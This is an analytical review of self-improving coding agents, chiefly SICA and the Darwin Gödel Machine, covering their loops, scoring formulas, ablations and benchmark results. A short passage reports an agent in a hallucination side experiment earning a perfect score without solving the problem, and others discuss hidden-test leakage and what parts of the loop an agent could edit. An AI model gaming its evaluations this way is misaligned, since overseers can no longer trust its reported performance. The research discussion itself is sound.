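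A case study on the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, shows how freely the agent can change its approach. In one run, after six failed attempts to improve its prompts, it deleted the call to the language model and wrote an ordinary program that solved every puzzle by trying the possible combinations. In other runs, the agent kept the language model and gained over 10 points by checking answers with code and over 15 by retrying with additional data.

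Yin and colleagues also varied the starting policy for this game. Weak policies improved more than strong ones, but they took longer and never overtook the results from Tree of Thoughts, the strongest starting point. The team concludes that current models struggle to invent anything better than the best published methods.

They also raise a possibility that resembles Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. As an agent adds to its own code, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand that code, so an agent that can revise all of itself at the start may later lose that ability. They did not test this, and 30 steps may be too few for the effect to appear.

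### One iteration of SICA

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) argue in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that Gödel Agent is not a coding agent in the usual sense, because it has special tools for altering small parts of itself. Their own agent, SICA, is a folder of ordinary Python files, which it edits with the same tools it uses for benchmark problems.

The starting agent already has a main agent that divides each problem among sub-agents for coding, general problem-solving and reasoning. Another model, the overseer, checks the work every 30 seconds by default and can send advice or cancel a stuck sub-agent. The starting agent's tools are more basic. It can open files and run shell commands, but to change one line with its editing tool, it has to write out the whole file.

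In each iteration, the program first tests the current agent, A_i, on every benchmark and adds the results to an archive that covers all earlier versions. It then picks the version with the highest utility so far as the meta-agent. The meta-agent analyzes the archive, chooses one improvement and makes it in a copy of its own code. The edited copy becomes A_{i+1}, which the program tests in the next iteration.

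The best version therefore edits its own code. If an edit does damage, the new version scores badly and the program returns to the earlier one. SICA is much better protected against harmful edits than STOP, but it always builds on the single top scorer, a greedy rule that Zhang and colleagues later tested against their own.

Robeyns and colleagues published the record of one such edit. A sub-agent compared past versions, looked up the problems they had done best and worst on, and recommended a tool for summarizing changes to files. A second sub-agent wrote the tool and some tests, then fixed the errors the tests revealed. A third checked the result independently. The edit took about ten minutes, and the listed model costs come to a little over $6.

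The second sub-agent made its corrections with a tool the starting agent did not have, which changes selected lines of a file. An earlier edit had evidently made a later one easier, as recursive self-improvement requires, but one example is not enough to measure how much it helped.

### The utility function

Robeyns and colleagues wanted agents that were quick and cheap as well as accurate. Their utility function gives half the weight to the benchmark score and a quarter each to cost and time:

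U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are per problem. The program cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its utility.

An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.85. One percentage point of benchmark score adds as much utility as saving 20 cents or six seconds per problem. An agent that gives up immediately at no cost gets 0.5, about the same as one that finds the right answer after spending $10 and almost the full five minutes. The utility function therefore strongly rewards making the agent faster, even where more time would solve more problems.

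### Fifteen iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The main run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the agent and OpenAI's o3-mini for the reasoning sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues tested each version on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. They also added two benchmarks of their own. In one, the agent must edit a file to match a target, and in the other, it must find where a program defines a given name, or symbol.

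The table gives each version's percentage score and the change that produced that version. A version may not be built on the one in the row above, because each edit starts from the best version so far. Robeyns and colleagues do not list the last change.

| Version | Change | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Symbol location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting agent | 17 | 65 | 82 | 35 |
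| 1 | Editor that chooses among editing methods | 14 | 62 | 87 | 32 |
| 2 | Faster tool for overwriting files | 17 | 58 | 92 | 31 |
| 3 | Editing by differences (diffs) | 22 | 64 | 82 | 33 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the diff checker | 38 | 54 | 88 | 31 |
| 5 | Summaries of relevant code | 30 | 59 | 89 | 31 |
| 6 | Clean-up of editing instructions | 37 | 64 | 96 | 31 |
| 7 | Tracking of file changes | 33 | 58 | 92 | 35 |
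| 8 | Shorter diff output | 27 | 64 | 93 | 33 |
| 9 | Symbol locator | 47 | 61 | 88 | 40 |
| 10 | Special handling of file-editing tasks | 46 | 66 | 87 | 41 |
| 11 | Size threshold for large files | 44 | 70 | 89 | 43 |
| 12 | Symbol locator with text search | 44 | 64 | 91 | 38 |
| 13 | Diffs adapted to their context | 27 | 61 | 86 | 40 |
| 14 | Faster symbol locator | 53 | 67 | 94 | 34 |
| 15 | Not listed | 51 | 71 | 91 | 40 |

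On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to a peak of 53% and finished at 51%. On LiveCodeBench it went from 65% to 71%, a difference of three problems out of 50. The average time per problem fell from 130 to 115 seconds, and the average cost from $1.91 to $1.70.

Two changes plausibly account for much of the gain. Editing by diffs lets the model write only the lines that change, which saves time and tokens. The symbol locator parses Python code into its grammatical structure, so the agent can go straight to a definition instead of searching through text. Robeyns and colleagues credit the locator with gains on other tasks as well as its own, but acknowledge that it may exploit the benchmark code being mostly Python.

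Individual edits are harder to match to jumps in the score. The score rose from 22% to 38% at version 4, whose only listed change was to simplify some tests and make the code easier to maintain. It fell to 27% at version 13, then almost doubled at version 14, whose change made an existing tool process less code. The scores are evidently noisy. As an estimate of performance on the full benchmark, a score near 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven points, so a ten-point swing between versions may be due to chance. It is also not entirely clear how the scores were calculated. A single pass over 50 pass-or-fail problems can produce only even percentages, so odd ones like 17% and 53% must reflect repeated runs, partial credit or a different number of problems.

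The rise from 17% to 51% is about four standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But Robeyns and colleagues measured it on the same 50 problems they used to choose among versions, and they report no score on held-out problems. Some of the improvement may be specific to those problems.

### A low starting point

Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple hand-built scaffold, much better than 17%. The scaffold has a prompt, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files by replacing exact strings. The model works until it decides it has finished or reaches the limit of its context, the text it can take in at once. Some attempts took over 100 turns.

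SICA's five-minute limit explains at least part of the difference. Robeyns and colleagues say that it probably lowered the initial scores, especially on SWE-bench, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper editing, which would matter less in an ordinary test. SICA started with a slow editor, so faster editing helped it finish within the limit. Its final score was close to that of a simple human-designed agent, though SICA had a stricter time limit.

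The 15 iterations cost about $7,000, most of which was probably spent on testing rather than writing changes. At an average of about $2 per problem, running all 16 versions on just the SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench problems would cost about $3,200, while the published example of an edit cost about $6.

The high cost of testing may also explain why there is only one main run and, as with STOP, no control in which the starting version makes every edit. Without that control, it is impossible to tell how much of the 34-point gain came from self-reference.

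### Little gain on reasoning problems

Robeyns and colleagues ran a second experiment on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's science questions. The loop's additions included a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and an independent checker, but scores barely improved.

o3-mini, the model behind the reasoning sub-agent, scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond by itself at its high-effort setting, an average of 83%. The full agent averaged 76%. In many runs, the main agent simply passed the question to o3-mini and made no use of the rest of the system.

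Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the additions did harm. o3-mini was trained to work through problems in a long chain of reasoning, and crude instructions on how to reason may interrupt that process, even if they might help an ordinary model. The team did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the better results on software problems. For those problems, the model needs tools to find and change code, so a better scaffold can help.

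Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, also found a limit on very hard tasks. A frozen model rewrote its own scaffold to play text-based games. Its progress scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four sets of moderately difficult games, but did not improve on NetHack, which was too hard for the model and gave it too little useful feedback. Scaffold changes appear to help most when a task is within the model's ability but awkward for it to do unaided.

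### The shortage of new ideas

According to Robeyns and colleagues, one of the main difficulties was getting the model to propose changes that were new, feasible and interesting. A poor idea wasted a lot of time, because the agent would implement it at length and then run a full round of tests. The failed version stayed in the archive, where in principle it could help later attempts avoid the same mistake.

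Early ideas strongly influenced later ones. If the first suggestions were poor, such as keeping copies of open files, later suggestions tended to be variations on them. Robeyns and colleagues call this path dependency and warn that it may make results vary considerably between runs. They completed only one full run on software problems, so the size of that variation is unknown.

Ten of the 14 listed changes concern editing files, and the other four concern finding or summarizing code. None makes the agent write several fixes and choose among them, or changes how it decides what to improve. Two of the four benchmarks directly test file editing and symbol location, which probably encouraged this narrow focus.

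Building only on the best version may have reinforced it. In their study of ADAS, El and colleagues found that agents designed from the best earlier ones generally behaved more alike than agents designed independently, with more overlap in the questions they answered correctly. SICA's meta-agent can read about every past version but can edit only the current best, so an idea that needs several steps before it improves performance has little chance to develop.

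## How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, is a loop in which a coding agent rewrites its own code and an archive keeps every working version. Any archived version can be the starting point for another rewrite. The company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia developed it. The name refers to Schmidhuber's proof-seeking Gödel machine and to Charles Darwin, because DGM replaces proof with trial and selection.

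DGM edits its own files much as SICA does. SICA always builds on its highest-scoring agent, but DGM often builds on a weaker one because several more changes to it might lead to a better design.

### The starting agent

The first agent consists of a frozen model, a short prompt and two tools. The prompt gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and the way to run the project's tests. The model chooses which tool to use at each step. On SWE-bench Verified, the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which SICA also used. On Polyglot, o3-mini solves the exercises because it is faster and has looser usage limits, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrites the agent's code.

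One tool runs shell commands. The other, the edit tool, can display a whole file, create a new file, or overwrite an existing one. Like SICA's first editor, it cannot change one line without rewriting the whole file.

The model can use the shell to work around the editor's limits, and the shell tool's description includes a command for displaying lines 10 to 25 of a file. So the model could already do much of what a better editor would allow, only less conveniently. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

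### One iteration

A run makes 80 attempts to create a new agent, two at a time on SWE-bench and four at a time on Polyglot. Each attempt follows the same procedure:

1. Draw a parent p from the archive.
2. Obtain a feature request based on p's test results.
3. Create a child: c = p(p, request).
4. Test c, which gives it a score s.
5. If c can still edit code, add (c, s) to the archive.

In step 3, the parent is both the editor and the code being edited, like the improver in STOP's formula.

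The feature request comes from a separate model, OpenAI's o1. For a typical request, o1 receives the parent's code, the description of a benchmark problem the parent failed to solve, the log of that attempt, the parent's attempted fix, and the hidden tests with their results. It summarizes what went wrong, lists possible improvements, picks one and describes it in the style of an issue on a software project. Its instructions are to propose an improvement to general coding ability rather than a remedy for that one problem. They also include design advice, such as making tools work for any project and not forcing the agent to use a particular tool.

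Zhang and colleagues chose o1 to diagnose the agents' failures because it reasoned better than the other models they could use at the time. They see no fundamental reason why an agent could not diagnose its own failures, but o1 makes every diagnosis in the published system.

The parent handles the request like any other coding task, except that the code it edits is its own. It reads the files, writes the feature and often adds tests for it. It works in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, under a strict time limit.

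The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Otherwise the program discards it, since it could not produce children. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the attempts produced a working agent.

### From failure to feature request

The logs that Zhang and colleagues released show how the program chooses what o1 will work on. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reconstructed the rules. On Polyglot, the program picks one of the parent's failed exercises at random. On SWE-bench, it sometimes assigns one of three goals that the designers wrote in advance:

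- "Solve empty patches" is for agents that often finish without changing any code. It is available if this happened on at least 10% of the parent's problems, and the program then chooses it a quarter of the time.
- "Solve stochasticity" concerns the variation between one attempt and the next. If the program has not chosen the previous goal, it chooses this one a quarter of the time.
- "Solve context length" is for agents that run out of room for text. If the parent has done so on a failed problem and the program has chosen neither of the other goals, it chooses this one a quarter of the time.

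Otherwise, o1 gets a random failed problem. This happens 75% of the time for a parent with neither empty patches nor context trouble, and 42% for a parent with both.

The parent agent receives only o1's proposal, not the failure that prompted it, and quite different failures can lead to the same proposal. Early in the SWE-bench run, three failures in two software projects all led o1 to propose an editor that could change a range of lines.

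He also tested whether a change helps more with the failure that prompted it than with the parent's other failures. In 145 changes from DGM and its experimental variants, the child solved the problem that prompted the change 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed problems 11.6% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the test would very probably have detected an advantage of ten percentage points for the problem that prompted the change.

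This gives little support to the idea that DGM finds the cause of each mistake and repairs it. The failure logs may still be useful, since o1 is instructed to propose general improvements, and a general improvement might help with every failure equally. The logs may serve more as a source of varied suggestions, which DGM then filters by their benchmark results.

### Choosing a parent

The program chooses parents by a weighted lottery. Agent i, with score α_i (from 0 to 1) and n_i working children, has the weight

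w_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Only an agent with a perfect score is ineligible.

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. Its midpoint is 0.5, and the 10 sets how steeply it rises. Between 20% and 50%, where most scores fall, scoring ten points higher roughly doubles an agent's weight. The second factor halves the weight of an agent with one working child and cuts it to a third for an agent with two.

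Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 1/5 | 0.100 | 27% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.047 | 1/6 | 0.008 | 2% |

The program is most likely to pick the 40% agent because that agent has no children yet. Four children have already tested ways to improve the 50% agent, and a fifth might repeat one of them, while no change to the 40% agent has been tried. A single working child is enough to make a 50% agent slightly less likely to be picked than a childless 40% agent. The 50% agent would need ten children before a childless 20% agent became more likely to be picked.

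The search therefore often picks new agents as parents. If the 40% agent in the table has a child that also scores 40%, the child has a 53% chance of being picked next, and its parent's chance falls to 26%. The search tends to follow a promising line for a few generations, then returns to older agents as the newer ones accumulate children.

Failed children do not reduce an agent's weight in parent selection, so the program can keep choosing an agent whose every change breaks its code.

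### Testing in stages

Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems costs about $350. At that rate, testing an agent on all 500 problems would cost about $2,900, and testing 80 agents would cost over $230,000. To avoid this, they test agents in stages and spend more on the ones that do well. A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench still takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000.

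Each child agent first attempts ten problems, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140, for a total of 200. Polyglot has only the first two stages, and running its 60 exercises with o3-mini costs about $5.

The 200 SWE-bench problems come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 of them are from Django, a web framework. The first ten are all from Django. The next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a documentation generator. Of the last 140, 118 are from Django and 22 are from Astropy, an astronomy library.

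Scores in the archive also differ in reliability because some agents are tested on more problems than others. The standard error is about six percentage points for an agent that solves 24 of 60 problems, and three and a half for one that solves 80 of 200. The selection formula doesn't account for this difference. If luck raises an agent's score from 40% to 46%, its selection weight rises by about half, and the program will build on it more often than its true ability warrants.

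### What the system cannot change

An agent in DGM can rewrite its prompts, its tools and the routine that decides when to call the model. In the released code, these are in a main file and a few folders beside it, and the loop itself runs from a different file, outside the agent's reach. Five parts stay the same throughout a run:

- the model's weights
- the rules for admitting agents to the archive
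- the formula for choosing parents
- the diagnosis step, including o1, its instructions and the three ready-made goals
- the benchmark and its scoring

Zhang and colleagues left the archive and the selection formula fixed because, they warn, letting the program change them could require exponentially more computing power. To judge a new selection rule, the program would have to run a whole search under it and see how good the resulting agents were. The loop is ordinary code, however, so a coding agent could in principle edit it too.

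DGM is therefore self-referential in a narrower sense than Schmidhuber's machine, which could rewrite even the part that searches for improvements. DGM can change the part of itself that writes an improvement, but not the parts that propose it, test it and select what to build on next. It would count as bounded self-refinement under Chen and colleagues' definition, because its measure of success never changes.

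### Is a better coder a better self-modifier?

The program never measures how good an agent is at improving agents. It relies on the benchmark score, which Zhang and colleagues assume also reflects this ability.

SICA's published edit used a tool that an earlier edit had added, which shows a plausible route from one to the other. In DGM, the parent also edits itself with whatever its ancestors have built, which may include a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and keeps the best.

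The assumption is easier to accept because o1 identifies what the parent lacks, and the parent only has to write the change. But this division of labor also limits how far the gains can compound, because the ideas for changes still come from the same model with the same instructions, however good the agent becomes.

The link between benchmark score and self-modification ability is weaker for Polyglot. The score measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini on short exercises in six languages, while self-modification uses that scaffold with Claude on a larger Python project.

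The evidence so far does not favor the assumption. If better agents made better changes, children of high-scoring parents should gain more. He did not find this in the SWE-bench run. The estimated gain fell slightly as the parent's score rose, though the result was also compatible with no relationship. This is not conclusive, because a strong agent has fewer easy improvements left and might need to be better at modifying itself just to gain as much as a weak one. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), who built a successor to DGM, also report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement.

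Outside programming, there is little reason to assume that an agent that gets better at its task will also get better at modifying itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which would not necessarily make it better at editing its own code. Their system therefore makes the improvement procedure editable as well.

### The winning line on SWE-bench

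Six changes separate the starting agent from the best agent that DGM found on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues print the code for each.

The first change makes the agent check its fix before submitting it. If the fix is empty or alters only test files, the agent restores the original code and tries again, for up to three attempts in total. The next change lets the edit tool show a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file.

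The third change, in agent 24, removes the overwrite command and adds string replacement. The model supplies the exact text to replace and the new text. The tool makes the replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file; otherwise it reports an error and leaves the file unchanged. Anthropic's simple hand-built scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet already used this method. Many later agents in the archive descend from agent 24.

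Zhang and colleagues compare agent 24 with agent 6. Both got a more precise editor, but agent 24 scored 40.5% and agent 6 scored 23.3%. The paper appears to have swapped the two agents' feature requests, since each describes the other agent's tool.

Agent 6's editor kept the overwrite command and added editing by line number and by "token", meaning any piece of text. Its code has at least two weaknesses:

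- A token edit replaces every occurrence of the text in the file, even if the model wanted to change only one.
- A safety check rejects an edit if the file's first three or last three lines are less than 70% similar to what they were. Suppose the model inserts a line at the top of a file. Two of the original first three lines are still among the new first three, so if the lines are about equally long, the similarity is about 67% and the tool refuses the edit. Programmers often need to add lines near the top of a file, for example to import a library.

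These faults support Zhang and colleagues' point that the same idea can succeed or fail depending on how an agent implements it, but they do not explain the whole gap. Agent 24 had also inherited line-range viewing, which agent 6 lacked, and judging by the two percentages, the agents faced different numbers of problems.

The fourth change handles conversations that become too long for the model. The agent has the model summarize everything but the two most recent messages, then continues from the summary.

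With the fifth change, the agent uses all three attempts instead of stopping at its first acceptable fix. It runs the project's existing tests on each acceptable fix, then has a judge, another call to a language model, choose among them. The sixth change shows the model its earlier fixes and their test results before each new attempt, and restricts the judge to fixes that tie for the best test score.

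The fifth change mainly adds search. The agent used to stop at one acceptable fix, but now it makes three attempts, which takes roughly three times as much compute. The sixth change makes better use of those attempts by letting the agent learn from the earlier ones.

People contributed more to these changes than the description of a bare starting agent suggests. The printed code shows that the starting agent already had functions for running a project's tests and for choosing between candidate fixes, but its main routine used neither until the fifth change connected them.

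Several changes also closely match the designers' three goals. Checking for empty fixes addresses the goal about empty patches, summarizing addresses the one about context length, and making several attempts is an obvious response to variation between attempts. If those goals prompted the changes, the loop mostly implemented the ideas and showed that they worked.

The best Polyglot agent gained similar features. It makes up to three attempts at an exercise, runs tests after each, and passes a summary of the results to the next attempt. Its editor also gained commands to view a range of lines, replace strings, insert text, and undo an edit. Two separate runs produced these similar features, which suggests that they are natural improvements for a model to propose when the starting agent is this simple.

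On the path to the best SWE-bench agent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but their descendants later outscored every earlier agent on the path. If the agents are numbered in iteration order, the first drop came from either the check for empty fixes or line-range viewing, and the second came from one of the last three changes.

A loop that kept only immediate gains would have discarded both agents. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary for general readers, presents such weaker ancestors as essential to later breakthroughs. The dips may be partly noise, since the program tests each agent only once and a useful change can score badly by chance. The archive is valuable either way because it gives an agent with a low score another chance, but only a real dip would be an example of a worse design leading to a better one.

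## What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved, and what produced the gains

In 80 iterations, DGM raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided its search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% for the first agent to 30.7% for the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the loop with one part removed. In one, the starting agent made every change, and about 60% of the gain still appeared, which leaves about 40% for self-reference.

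### Luck in the Polyglot score

The first agent solved 7 of the 50 Polyglot exercises, and the best agent solved 19. On all 225 exercises, their scores correspond to about 32 and 69 solved. The best agent still more than doubled the first agent's score, but the gain shrank from 24 percentage points to 16.5.

A drop like this is normal when researchers test many agents on a small sample and pick the top scorer. For an agent with a true solve rate of 31%, the score on 50 exercises has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If an archive held twenty such agents and their scores varied independently, the best would score about 43% on average. The extra 12 points would be luck and would disappear on new exercises. The effect is smaller in DGM because all the agents face the same 50 exercises and tend to solve the same ones.

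The starting agent scored almost the same on the 50 exercises as on the full set, which suggests that the 50 were not unusually easy. Nobody had picked that agent for its score, so selection had not inflated its result on the 50.

Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the loop's changes happened to suit those 50 exercises. The full benchmark includes the 50, so even 30.7% may slightly overstate how well the best agent does on other exercises. If it solved the same 19 again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%.

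Zhang and colleagues give no score on the full SWE-bench benchmark. Their best agent's 50.0% means it solved 100 of the 200 problems used in the search. By their cost estimate, running it on the other 300 would have cost about $1,750. Luck probably inflated this score less than the Polyglot one, because it averages out more over 200 problems. An agent had to do well on 60 problems before it was given the other 140, but a lucky gain of six percentage points on the 60 would add less than two points to the score on all 200. Luck may explain a few points of the 30-point rise, but not most of it.

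### What the loop gained without self-reference

Zhang and colleagues ran a control for DGM in which the starting agent g₀ makes every change, so the child of a parent p is c = g₀(p, request) instead of c = p(p, request). The papers on STOP and SICA don't include such a run.

The control keeps the archive, the random selection of parents and o1's diagnoses. Its agents can still accumulate better tools for solving benchmark problems, but they never use those tools to edit an agent.

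Zhang and colleagues also tested two other versions of the loop. One is greedy and always builds on the top scorer, as SICA does. The other has no archive and always builds on the most recent working agent. The table shows each version's best score and how much of DGM's gain over the starting agent it achieved.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Share of gain | Polyglot (50 exercises) | Share of gain |
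|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | – | 14.0% | – |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 100% | 38.0% | 100% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 66% | 30.0% | 67% |
| No self-reference | 39.0% | 63% | 28.0% | 58% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 10% | 14.0% | 0% |

On SWE-bench, the control without self-reference achieved (39.0 − 20.0) / (50.0 − 20.0), or 63%, of the full system's gain. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 points on Polyglot are the paper's best estimate of what self-reference added. Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is essential for sustained gains. The control's progress did taper off early, but by then it had made most of the improvement.

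The shares do not add up to 100%, because the parts of the loop depend on each other. For example, a better editor is less useful if the loop keeps applying it to a bad agent.

Removing the archive lowered scores the most, but it took away protection against bad changes as well as open-ended exploration. Without an archive, the loop has to build on its latest working agent even if that agent is much worse than the one before, so a single bad change can hold back every later agent. The greedy version never deliberately builds on a weaker agent, but it can always go back to its best one. It recovered 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench and 16 of the 24 lost on Polyglot, so most of the archive's value seems to come from protection against bad changes. DGM's willingness to build on weaker agents may account for the remaining 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

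### Runs and budgets

Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If all three runs were scored on the same 50 exercises, the scores must have been 38%, 42% and 42%, so the run in the main results, at 38.0%, was the weakest. Using the average instead lowers the share of the gain achieved without self-reference from 58% to 52%.

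Each of the other results appears to come from one run. The control's 28.0% on Polyglot is well below DGM's range, which is reasonable evidence that self-reference helped if the control varies as little as DGM did. But three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, and the control may vary more. SICA's developers warned that early ideas can shape an entire run, and a loop that happens to find a good editing tool early could do much better than one that does not.

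The SWE-bench comparison is weaker because each version ran only once. The number of problems behind the control's 39.0% is also unclear. The 11-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors if the control was scored on 200 problems, as DGM was, but about 1.5 if it was scored on only 60. Neither estimate accounts for variation between runs.

Each version ran for 80 iterations. The full DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run without self-reference and the run without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The full DGM produced more working agents, which needed more testing. It also had more candidates to pick the best from, though this probably accounts for only a point or two of its lead.

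A researcher could run the control twice for the price of one DGM run and keep the better result. Zhang and colleagues reply that a costly method that keeps improving is better than a cheaper one that stalls. That is a good reason not to run the control for longer, but a second run would start from scratch and might find better ideas early.

They also expect costs to fall as models improve, and point to Polyglot as a much cheaper test. Testing an agent on 60 exercises costs about $5, so testing 80 agents costs at most about $400. Repeating the Polyglot ablations would therefore have been affordable.

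### Better self-modification or a better editor?

The paper includes one fairly direct measure of whether the agents got better at modifying agents. In the full DGM, 41 of 80 attempted changes on SWE-bench (51.3%) produced an agent that could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the starting agent made every change. If the attempts are independent, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors.

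This is some of the best evidence that self-reference was useful. But it concerns whether an agent can change its code without breaking it, not whether the change is good. An analysis of the same run by He did not find that better parents made bigger improvements.

The starting agent's whole-file editor may explain much of the difference, since rewriting entire files gets harder as agents add features. The control had to use this editor for all 80 iterations, while DGM's agents could replace it. Self-reference may therefore have helped mainly by removing a handicap that the designers had built in. That would be a real benefit, but it would happen only once and so would not compound as recursive self-improvement requires.

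A control could test this by having the starting agent still make every change, but with the string-replacement tool that agent 24 introduced. If this control reached about 50% on SWE-bench, the better tool would be enough to explain the advantage of self-reference. If it still stalled near 39%, the later improvements must have helped too. The published ablations do not include this control.

The scores along the best agent's lineage fit the first explanation slightly better. Agent 24 reached 40.5%, achieving about two-thirds of the total gain, after three changes, the last of which was string replacement. The control reached about the same score without self-reference. This evidence is not conclusive, because the control may have reached that score with different features.

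Part of the remaining gain may come from making more attempts at each problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They did not give the starting agent three attempts and a judge, so it is unclear how much of the later gain a larger budget alone could have produced.

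### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

To test whether the improvements were general, Zhang and colleagues compared the starting agent with the best agent under conditions the search had not used. They ran some tests with a different model and some on the other benchmark.

| Search benchmark | Test benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
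| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Not changed for the test | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Not changed for the test | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The largest gain was with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench. This newer model did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the starting scaffold, but with the evolved scaffold it solved 119 of the 200 problems, 19 more than the older model did. The starting scaffold evidently limited the newer model. DGM used the same 200 problems in its search, so the test shows that the improvements work with another model, but not that they work on new problems.

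On Polyglot, changing the model almost eliminated the gain. With either version of Claude, the evolved agent solved about three more exercises out of 225 than the starting agent, which could easily be chance. This is very weak evidence that the improvements generalize across models, though Zhang and colleagues cite it as support.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% on Polyglot with the starting scaffold, slightly more than o3-mini did after 80 iterations of improvement, so switching models would have helped as much as the entire run. One possible explanation is that most Polyglot exercises involve writing a single short file from scratch, so an editor that can only overwrite whole files is little hindrance. The loop may instead have fixed problems with the scaffold that affected o3-mini but not Claude.

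Moving agents between benchmarks gave mixed results. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, solving only four fewer exercises than the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The two benchmarks have no problems in common, and Polyglot includes five languages that SWE-bench does not. This result is the best evidence that DGM found generally useful features.

In the other direction, the Polyglot agent solved only about nine more SWE-bench problems than the starting agent, a difference of roughly one standard error. This is surprising because the Polyglot agent had gained much the same features as the SWE-bench agent. Either the details of these features matter a great deal, or something else produced much of the gain on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues expect some specialization and even consider it desirable, because repairing a large project and writing a short program call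 for different scaffolds. They suggest running DGM on a wider mix of tasks to evolve a more general agent.

Another search was guided only by Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent did slightly better in Python than the one from the ordinary search and somewhat worse in the other languages. It still clearly outperformed the starting agent in those languages, so its improvements were not limited to Python.

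### Hidden tests and the choice of starting agent

The diagnosis step gives o1 the hidden tests, so o1 could in principle leak information that helps with only one failed problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized solutions or changes made to fit particular tests. They also argue that the improvements would not have transferred so well if they depended on leaked answers.

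The SWE-bench agent's result on Polyglot supports this argument, because answers to Django problems would be useless there. The features in the winning agent's lineage are also general tools and procedures. But transfer can only show that part of the gain is general. Some changes may still have helped especially with the problems used in the search, and a score on the 300 unused SWE-bench problems would have been a better test of this.

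The 200 problems also include some of the flawed and memorized ones that OpenAI described when it stopped using the benchmark. The tests for one Django problem require a parameter named "edit_only", which the description does not clearly ask for. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall details of the original fixes for three other problems, all among the 200. Those models are newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DGM used, so their recall does not show what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorized.

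A weak starting agent makes a large gain easier to achieve. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent so that any improvement would be easy to see, which suits an experiment on whether the loop works at all. But the size of the gain then depends heavily on what the designers left out of that agent. Comparing the final score with what people had already achieved using the same model is a better way to judge how good DGM is at designing agents.

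A score can also rise without the improvement its designers want. In a side experiment on hallucination, one agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem.

### Comparison with human-built agents

On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues compared DGM with OpenHands (CodeAct v2.1), an open-source coding agent. As of April 2025, this version had the highest score of any open-source system whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. Using the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model as DGM, it solved 53.0% of all 500 problems. Of the 200 used to test DGM, it solved 102 (51.0%), and DGM's best agent solved 100.

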